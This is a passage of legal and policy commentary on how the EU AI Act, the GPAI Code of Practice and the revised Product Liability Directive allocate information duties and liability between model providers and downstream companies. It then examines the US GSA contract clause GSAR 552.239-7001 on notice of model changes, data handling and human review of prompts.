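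### The written agreement with suppliers

The Lyon company rents a model and builds its own system, so it relies on Article 25(4) instead. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The help must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things a third party might supply, which removed any doubt that a rented model counts.

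This rule could give the Lyon company leverage. A model provider that usually refers small customers to its standard terms would have to agree to something more specific if those terms don't already cover what the company needs. But the article sets no minimum warranty, liability cap or response time. A supplier could promise thorough documentation and still sell its model "as is", with liability limited to twelve months' fees.

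The rule applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't help the company behind the furniture assistant. It also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models.

Article 25(4) seems to require a written agreement on help with compliance, which could cause trouble for companies that download a model. If the Lyon company used a free model from a public website, it would have no obvious contact at the developer and no agreement beyond the licence. A developer that gives a model away has little reason to negotiate an agreement with every company that downloads it.

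The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, may publish model contract terms for these agreements. Companies won't have to use them, but a small buyer could cite them as a reasonable starting point.

### What a model provider has to disclose

Every company that builds a product on a general-purpose model is entitled to some information about the model, whether or not the product is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the model provider to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.

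The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the size and format of its inputs and outputs. The model provider must also describe the type and origin of its training data and how it selected and cleaned that data.

The annex doesn't mention test results, which the model provider has to document for the AI Office and national authorities. The Lyon company could still argue that it can't have a good understanding of a model's limitations without seeing how the model performed. The model provider may answer that some results are trade secrets, and that Article 53 protects confidential business information and intellectual property.

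Many model providers will use *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July. Signatories commit to giving downstream providers the standard documentation without waiting for a request. They also agree to answer requests for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, and to keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

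The code comes with a form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks who should receive each item:

| Downstream providers receive | Only authorities receive, on request |
|---|---|
| The model's name and its public versions | Evidence that a model is authentic |
| The names of any earlier models it modifies | The reasons for the main design choices |
| The model's size, as a range | The computing power used in training |
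| Broad sources of training data, such as web pages or user data | How the provider obtained and selected the data |
| How the provider cleaned the data | How the provider addressed bias in the data |

The last item in the right-hand column may be the most important on the form for a hiring tool, because if the training data associated delivery driving with men, the tool might rank women lower. The Lyon company won't receive this information automatically, but it can ask for it under the 14-day commitment, arguing that it needs the information to comply with the Act.

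The form also gives downstream providers less than the annex appears to require. Annex XII lists the number of parameters, while the form gives downstream providers only a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. The difference matters little for a hiring tool, but it suggests that the drafters gave some weight to model providers' secrets.

### Updates to the same model

Deployers have often learned of changes to a model only after their products began to behave differently. The Act partly remedies this by requiring providers to keep a model's documentation current throughout its life. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) counts everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life, so an update doesn't create a new model in law.

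Neither Article 53 nor the code's transparency chapter requires notice before an update. A model provider could change how its model handles foreign diplomas and revise the documentation afterwards. It may not need to revise the documentation at all if the change affects nothing covered there. The Lyon company still needs to run its own regular tests and to have a clause in its supply contract that requires such notice.

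### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A company that further trains a rented or downloaded model can become a model provider itself. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary, says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

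Suppose the original model took 5 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, and the Lyon company uses 10²¹ to fine-tune it on old job applications. The threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, so the company is below it by a factor of about 17,000. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, it uses a fixed threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this is a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, and the company is far below both. Even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, as the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes.

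Cursor would probably have crossed the threshold with Composer 2. According to a Cursor executive's figure, the company used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot had used on the Kimi base, or nine times the threshold. The Commission's form would have required Cursor to name Kimi to any company building a product on Composer 2. But the form is not meant for ordinary customers, so programmers who used Cursor would still have depended on what the company chose to tell them.

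A company can also become a model provider without modifying the model. If the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU and a downstream company brings the model there inside a product, that company takes on the model provider's duties. This rule matters for a deployer that buys from an unofficial reseller to get around a regional ban, because it is unlikely to have the information it would need to document the model.

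### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, order changes and remove a model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's first known steps have been requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Several campaign groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament have urged EU leaders to use the stronger powers too. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what model providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations.

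The documentation that downstream companies receive has the same weakness. The Lyon company can read that the provider removed certain material from the training data, but it can't inspect the data.

If the documentation is missing or seems wrong, the company can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It must identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give reasons for the complaint, with supporting evidence where possible. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but sets no deadline for resolving them. A small company may hesitate to complain about the supplier its whole product depends on, and even a successful complaint won't compensate it for lost customers.

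### How DataRobot passes the information on

DataRobot, an American company whose platform other businesses use to build AI applications, offers models from many suppliers. In its policy of 9 October 2026, DataRobot (2026) calls itself a component supplier under Article 25(4). The policy lists the models in groups and links each group to its supplier's terms, technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data and safety documents. It also requires users to follow each supplier's terms as if they had dealt with that supplier directly.

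A customer can therefore find the documents for dozens of models in one place. A company building a hiring tool on the platform would otherwise need days to collect them.

But some of the links are poor. The list has "n/a" for the training-data summaries of several models from Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. This doesn't mean either company broke the law, because older models have until August 2027 to comply. The entry for Claude models bought through Amazon Bedrock is harder to excuse. Its training-data links include a technical report on Nova, Amazon's own family of models, but no summary from Anthropic. The same policy links to Anthropic's own reports for the Claude models that DataRobot gets directly from Anthropic.

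The mix-up is probably a clerical error, but the Lyon company could copy it into its own compliance file and describe the wrong model's training data to a regulator. The company should open every link, check that the document describes the model it uses, and save a dated copy. It also should not treat DataRobot's legal label as settled, because a supplier's role depends on what it does.

### Gaps in the written agreements

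Article 25(4) assumes that the maker of a high-risk system can sign an agreement with each of its suppliers. Schnurr argues that this will often be impossible. If the Lyon company had built its tool on a finished assistant, it might have a contract with the assistant's seller but none with the company that trained the model. An agent may also call an outside search service while running, and the search company may not know that its service has become part of a hiring tool.

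Schnurr compares two ways to organise the exchange. In a bilateral system, the Lyon company would make separate agreements with everyone whose work affects its tool. In a sequential system, it would make agreements only with its direct suppliers, and each of them would get what it needed from its own suppliers. Schnurr prefers the sequential system because it follows contracts that already exist. However, the Act barely covers what suppliers owe one another further up the chain, so each link would depend on what those companies negotiated.

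The Lyon company must keep its system's automatic logs as far as it controls them, but it usually can't see the logs on the model provider's servers. Those logs could be important if a candidate complains about coming last, because the company can produce the prompt and the answer but may not know whether a filter affected the answer. The Act also requires the company to report and investigate serious incidents but gives its suppliers no matching duty to help, so any help the model provider owes has to come from the written agreement.

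Schnurr recommends that these agreements cover both information that the supplier sends unprompted, such as notice of an update, and information that the customer can request. Very sensitive material, such as details of security weaknesses, could go to a regulator or a trusted outside body that would check it and keep it confidential. The Act provides no clear legal basis for sending such material to a regulator instead of the customer.

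Schnurr would also limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier that marketed its model for hiring, or knowingly accepted that use, could not rely on such a term. The proposal would spare a search company from answering questionnaires about software it does not know about, but it would leave the Lyon company dependent on its host for information that only the model provider has. CERRE's project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, some of which would benefit from narrower duties. Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions.

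Official guidance could settle many of these questions. According to CERRE, the AI Office was still working on guidelines about substantial modification and responsibilities along the value chain in June 2026. Schnurr found that companies building on models were already asking their suppliers for clarity about high-risk duties, so some will probably sign agreements before they know what the Commission expects.

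### The Act and the four kinds of promise

The Act helps a deployer least with promises about data. Suppose the Lyon company tells the shop that nobody trains AI on its applicants' CVs. The model provider's form shows only whether the provider used "user data" of some kind, not whose data it was. Annex XII also doesn't cover how long the provider keeps prompts. For those promises, the company still has to rely on its contract and the data-protection rules for processors.

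The company gets more help with a promise about which model it uses. The form names the public versions and any earlier model they modify, so the company can avoid unknowingly advertising a relabelled model as an original. But the documentation describes what the model provider released, and a dishonest host can attach the right documentation to the wrong model. Only the authorities receive the evidence of authenticity that might expose the host.

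Once the high-risk rules apply, the Lyon company itself becomes legally responsible for claims about safety and fairness. It has to test the finished tool, examine any data it uses for training, and state the tool's accuracy in its instructions. If it writes that the ranking is 95% accurate but its own tests show 85%, it can't use the model provider's documentation as a defense.

The company can promise most confidently what its tool will do when that depends on the company's own design. For example, it can build the tool so that no candidate receives a rejection until a person has reviewed the file. It can be less confident in promising that the tool will always summarise CVs accurately, because an update to the model could make the summaries less accurate, and the Act gives the company no general right to advance notice of updates.

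Even where the Act requires a model provider to supply information, it doesn't make the provider responsible for a deployer's advertising. Suppose the documentation wrongly states that the model can read 500 pages at once, and the Lyon company advertises that its tool reads every page of every application. The Commission could fine the model provider for inaccurate documentation, but the Lyon company would still be responsible to the shop for its advertisement under contract law and the EU's rules against misleading advertising.

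The Act doesn't give the Lyon company a right to compensation from the model provider either. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The documentation can still help the company in an ordinary lawsuit. It is a written statement from the model provider, so it may support a claim for misrepresentation, and it helps show that the company had good grounds for what it told the shop.

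### What the new product-liability rules add

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people who suffer certain kinds of harm claim compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

The revised directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

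Both the maker of a finished product and the maker of a defective component can be liable, and a component can be software or a digital service, which could include a rented model. If a child developed a medically recognised psychological illness after conversations with a talking toy bear, the parents could claim against both the toymaker and the model provider. Each company found liable would owe the full amount, and neither could use a contract to limit what it owed the child.

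The model provider would have a defence if the defect came from the bear's design rather than the model, as OpenAI might have argued over Kumma. If the toymaker pays, it can seek a contribution from the model provider, but their contract may affect how much it gets. The directive specifically upholds a promise not to seek a contribution from a very small or small software company.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale. It can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An update that substantially changes an older product can bring that product under the new rules, because the directive treats the changed product as newly released.

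Injured people often can't see how software works, so the directive makes their cases easier to prove. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, so claimants could use some breaches of the AI Act to help prove a defect.

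Whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect is less certain. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. According to the revised directive's introduction, information is not a product.

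If the furniture assistant gave a shopper dangerous instructions for releasing a recliner's spring, the assistant's maker could rely on that case. The shopper could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, while the assistant's software produced the instructions itself. That seems the better argument, but no court has yet decided the question under the revised directive.

Only individuals can claim, though a company such as an insurer can take over an injured person's claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, data used for professional purposes, and damage to the defective product itself. It also excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies non-commercially, but a company that builds such software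 into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

The directive therefore doesn't help the Lyon company if it loses customers because of a faulty model, or the shop if the tool recommends an unsuitable driver. It also offers little to a good driver whom the tool ranks last because of her sex. She can't claim under it for lost wages alone, and its introduction rules out liability for discrimination or a breach of privacy in itself. She would have to bring a discrimination claim against the shop under Dutch equality law, and the shop would then have to recover its loss from the Lyon company under their contract.

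## The US government's proposed clause for contractors that use language models

The EU's AI Act leaves advance notice of model updates to contracts. In the US, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies buy through, has drafted a clause on this for government purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001. It would make a contractor answer for the companies behind its language model and report changes in the model's behaviour.

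GSA sought comments on the clause from 17 June to 3 August 2026 through a Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, for the news site FedScoop, that GSA had issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own purchasing regulations before it finishes a formal rule. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and officials can add it to existing ones. GSA still plans a formal rule, with another round of comments, but has given no date.

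*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the final clause covers chatbots, agents and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The clause generally doesn't apply when a contractor's staff use a chatbot internally. The June draft exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools that use AI, so an agency buying an assistant like Copilot is now more likely to need the clause.

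### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA's earlier draft from March, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), banned AI components that foreign companies made or controlled, and gave the government a licence to use a contractor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". In June GSA limited the licence to the purposes of the contract and replaced the ban with a requirement to use American-run models as far as possible, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

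| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | All AI systems | Language models that process government data | Products with a language model as a material feature that handles government data |
| Suppliers covered | Any "service provider" | Four roles, each with its own terms | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Access to a new model before the old one goes | 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor ones | A minimum evaluation period | The March periods, but only "reasonable efforts" |
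| Contractor's liability for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | No cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | 25% of the affected order |

Civil-liberties groups objected most to the "unbiased AI principles", which GSA included because of a 2025 executive order against ideological bias in the AI that agencies buy. The June draft required contractors to ensure that a model was truthful and non-partisan. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups criticised the principles in a joint letter.

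GSA removed the list of principles. The contractor must now make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the final version to do much less harm, but thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. A contractor can't test for content that nobody has defined, and usually can't retrain a model that fails the government's test.

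Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the government, wanted GSA to withdraw the whole proposal and argued that the agency had no authority to make a government-wide rule. GSA went ahead with a revised version. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the revisions reflected the comments and were meant to cut duplicate compliance work and clarify what contractors had to do. GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so commenters have to work out from the new text which of their objections the agency accepted.

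### Answering for the suppliers

Suppose the software company behind the furniture assistant sells it to a federal agency, whose staff use it to ask when their new desks will arrive. The company signs the contract with the government, which makes it the prime contractor.

The June draft divided the chain into four roles. The "developer" trains the model, the "operator" hosts it, the "integrator" configures it for a particular use, and the "service provider" delivers the finished product. The software company would fill the last two roles. It would have to give its host GSA's flow-down terms for operators, and give its model provider the separate terms for developers.

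Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe an alternative to these flow-downs. The contractor could get a written attestation from someone with authority at the supplier that the supplier had implemented the requirements. This would be much easier for a large model provider, which could give every contractor the same statement.

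An attestation may protect the contractor less than a contract term, because it describes what the supplier has done and doesn't necessarily promise that the supplier will keep doing it. The contractor also can't check most of the attestation. A contractor that passes on a false attestation in good faith may still have breached its contract with the agency. If it had good reason to doubt the attestation, it could face a much larger claim under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a material false statement to get paid by the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth.

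The draft also gave the contractor 72 hours to report any known failure by a supplier to follow the clause. For example, if the host admits at 5 p.m. on Friday that it has kept the agency's questions too long, the contractor must report this by 5 p.m. on Monday. If the host doesn't disclose the failure, the contractor has no known failure to report. The final clause limits this duty to material violations.

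GSA dropped the four roles from the final version. The obligations now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this in its comments, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, had called the flow-downs unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may never deal with the companies that download their models.

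Nvidia's principle works well for promises about data, since a model provider that never receives the agency's questions can't leak them, but less well for promises about behaviour. If a host runs its own copy of a model and sends nothing to the model provider, the provider probably doesn't count as a subcontractor. It would then have no duty under the clause to report that a new version has weaker safeguards, even though it is the company most likely to know.

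The prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. In June GSA asked the contractor to exercise due diligence in choosing and overseeing its suppliers, and the final version asks for "best efforts" to do so. American courts disagree on what that phrase means, so it is unclear whether the new standard is stricter. In practice, the contractor will need its flow-down terms, its suppliers' attestations and a record of what it checked.

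### Following one model through the deadlines

The June draft set four deadlines for reporting changes:

- 30 days before a planned material change, such as a new model, a new supplier or different data protection controls
- 30 days before withdrawing or replacing a model, with access to its successor for a minimum period
- seven days after identifying a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output worse or less truthful
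- immediately for an emergency or unplanned change

The March draft already required 30 days' notice before a contractor added or materially changed a supplier of AI, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Any such deadline is weak because the model provider often decides when a model changes. According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), GSA partly accepted this in the final clause. When a third party controls a model's retirement, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of learning of the retirement and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

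Suppose the model provider announces on Monday 1 March 2027 that it will retire the assistant's model on 30 April, 60 days later. Under the June draft, the software company could have waited until 31 March to tell the agency. Under the final clause, it must tell the agency by 8 March, so GSA's more lenient rule gives the agency an earlier warning in this case. But if a supplier gives only 14 days' notice, no contractor could have met the June deadline, and under the final clause the agency may hear only a week before the model is retired.

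The agency should also get 30 days to try a major new version while the old one still runs, so it needs access by 31 March. If the provider doesn't release the new version until 12 April, the agency gets only 18 days, but the software company has still complied if it made the required efforts.

Suppose that on 10 March the provider also adjusts a filter without telling anyone, and the assistant's share of correct answers falls from 95% to 88%. The software company discovers the fall in its monthly test on 2 April. It has seven days to report it, so the agency may not find out until 9 April, 30 days after the change. The company has met its deadline, even though the agency's staff have received worse answers for a month.

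The notice has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. The software company can report the effects and how it tested the change, but only the model provider knows what it changed and why.

Passing the seven-day term down the chain would help only if the contractor shortened it for its suppliers. If the model provider, the host and the software company each took seven days after learning of the problem, the agency might not hear of it until 21 days after the provider found it. The software company should therefore ask its suppliers to report within a day or two.

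Because the seven days run from when the contractor identifies a problem, contractors also have a reason not to look for problems. A company that never tests its assistant may never have to send the agency the notices that a careful competitor sends repeatedly. GSA reduced this problem by letting the government run its own automated tests on the product as its staff use it, and the contractor must use its best efforts to provide the tools.

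Agencies can also get a partial summary of how an answer was produced, including which model a request went to, if the system records it. That could reveal that a filter had passed a question to a weaker model, but not that a model had changed while keeping the same name.

### When a model provider wants to read flagged prompts

The June draft required "eyes off" handling of government data. Letson and colleagues list the controls, which included processing data without human review of its content, technical barriers to stop staff from viewing it, and logs that recorded activity without showing the data.

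A model provider may have the opposite requirement. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, for example, approved employees can normally read some of the prompts that Anthropic's software flags. Suppose a guard at the agency asks the assistant how to open a filing cabinet with a jammed lock. The provider's software wrongly flags this as a question about burglary, and one of the provider's employees reads the conversation. The software company would have violated the June terms even though nobody on its own staff saw the question.

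The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wrote *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) on behalf of companies that sell to the government. It told GSA that contractors who build on someone else's model generally cannot stop commercial providers from having people review content.

GSA loosened the restriction in the final clause, which lets companies that provide hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services access government data, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The model provider could argue that reviewing flagged prompts is a security service, and that it is necessary because the provider won't supply the model without it. The agency could reply that the assistant can answer questions about desks without anyone reading them, and that the review mainly protects other people from misuse of the model.

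The provider has a reasonable case, especially since the summaries available to agencies must cover access by human reviewers where the system records it. That suggests GSA expects some human review. But the wording doesn't clearly permit such review for the provider's own safety policy, so a contractor should get the agency's written agreement before relying on this reading.

The clause overrides the contractor's conflicting commercial terms, including any that users accept by clicking a button. But a model provider that hasn't agreed to the clause can still insist on its own terms. The contractor may then have to choose between breaking its promise to the agency and giving up the model.

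The software company could avoid the conflict by using a model that doesn't come with human review. A system in which the customer stores the prompts, such as Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, solves only part of the problem if the software company is the customer, because its staff might then have to read flagged messages. It would be safer for the agency to hold the records in its own cloud account and have its own staff handle the alerts.

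Deletion can cause a similar conflict. At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including copies and backups, and document that it has done so, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. If the model provider keeps flagged prompts after that, the contractor can't truthfully report that every copy is gone.

### Whether large model providers will sign

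Small contractors can't count on large model providers to accept these terms. The Coalition says most contractors use or adapt a language model rather than own and operate one, and lack the technical access or bargaining power to make a provider comply. It cites, for example, the June draft's requirement that contractors certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. Providers typically don't share that information with customers.

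The Coalition's members would benefit from lighter duties, but its description fits the standard contracts that model providers offer. Larger companies made the same complaint. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes Palantir's objection to being responsible for "every aspect" of how another company's AI works. If Palantir doubts that it can control its suppliers' models, the furniture assistant's maker is unlikely to be able to control the model it uses.

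Even the federal government can't always get a provider to accept its terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Department of Defense, which had reportedly demanded the right to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". This is only weak evidence that providers would reject the GSA clause, because a provider that refuses to give up its limits on military use might still agree to delete data or report changes.

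Some of the clause's terms should be easy for providers to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI already promise not to train on business customers' data by default, and both publish model retirement dates that a contractor can forward within five business days. The seven-day notice of worse output is harder to accept, because a provider would have to admit to a fault while still working out the cause. In 2025 Anthropic didn't explain its server faults until more than five weeks after the first one began.

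Large providers will probably not negotiate with each small contractor. They have more reason to write one attestation or one set of government terms for all contractors, or to leave this to the cloud companies that host their models. A small contractor could then comply by buying the government version, probably at a higher price.

The Coalition asked GSA to excuse contractors when a model provider refuses to change its standard terms or disclose information. GSA softened the wording of some duties, but contractors still have to implement the clause. PSC asked for a phased start, but GSA made the clause mandatory about three weeks after issuing it, which left small companies little time to find out what their suppliers would agree to.

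A contractor could also run an open-weight model on machines it controls. It would then decide when to update the model and who could read the data, but it would need the staff and equipment to run it. It would also have to check where the model came from. GSA lets contractors leave the foreign-control terms out of their flow-downs for fully open models, whose code and training data are public, but not for models with only public weights.

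A contractor that accepts the clause without getting matching promises from its suppliers bears any liability that their promises don't cover. If the agency ends a $200,000 order for cause, the contractor would lose the work and could owe up to $50,000 for removing the assistant. It could recover that money from the model provider only if the provider had broken one of its own promises, and then usually no more than a year's fees.
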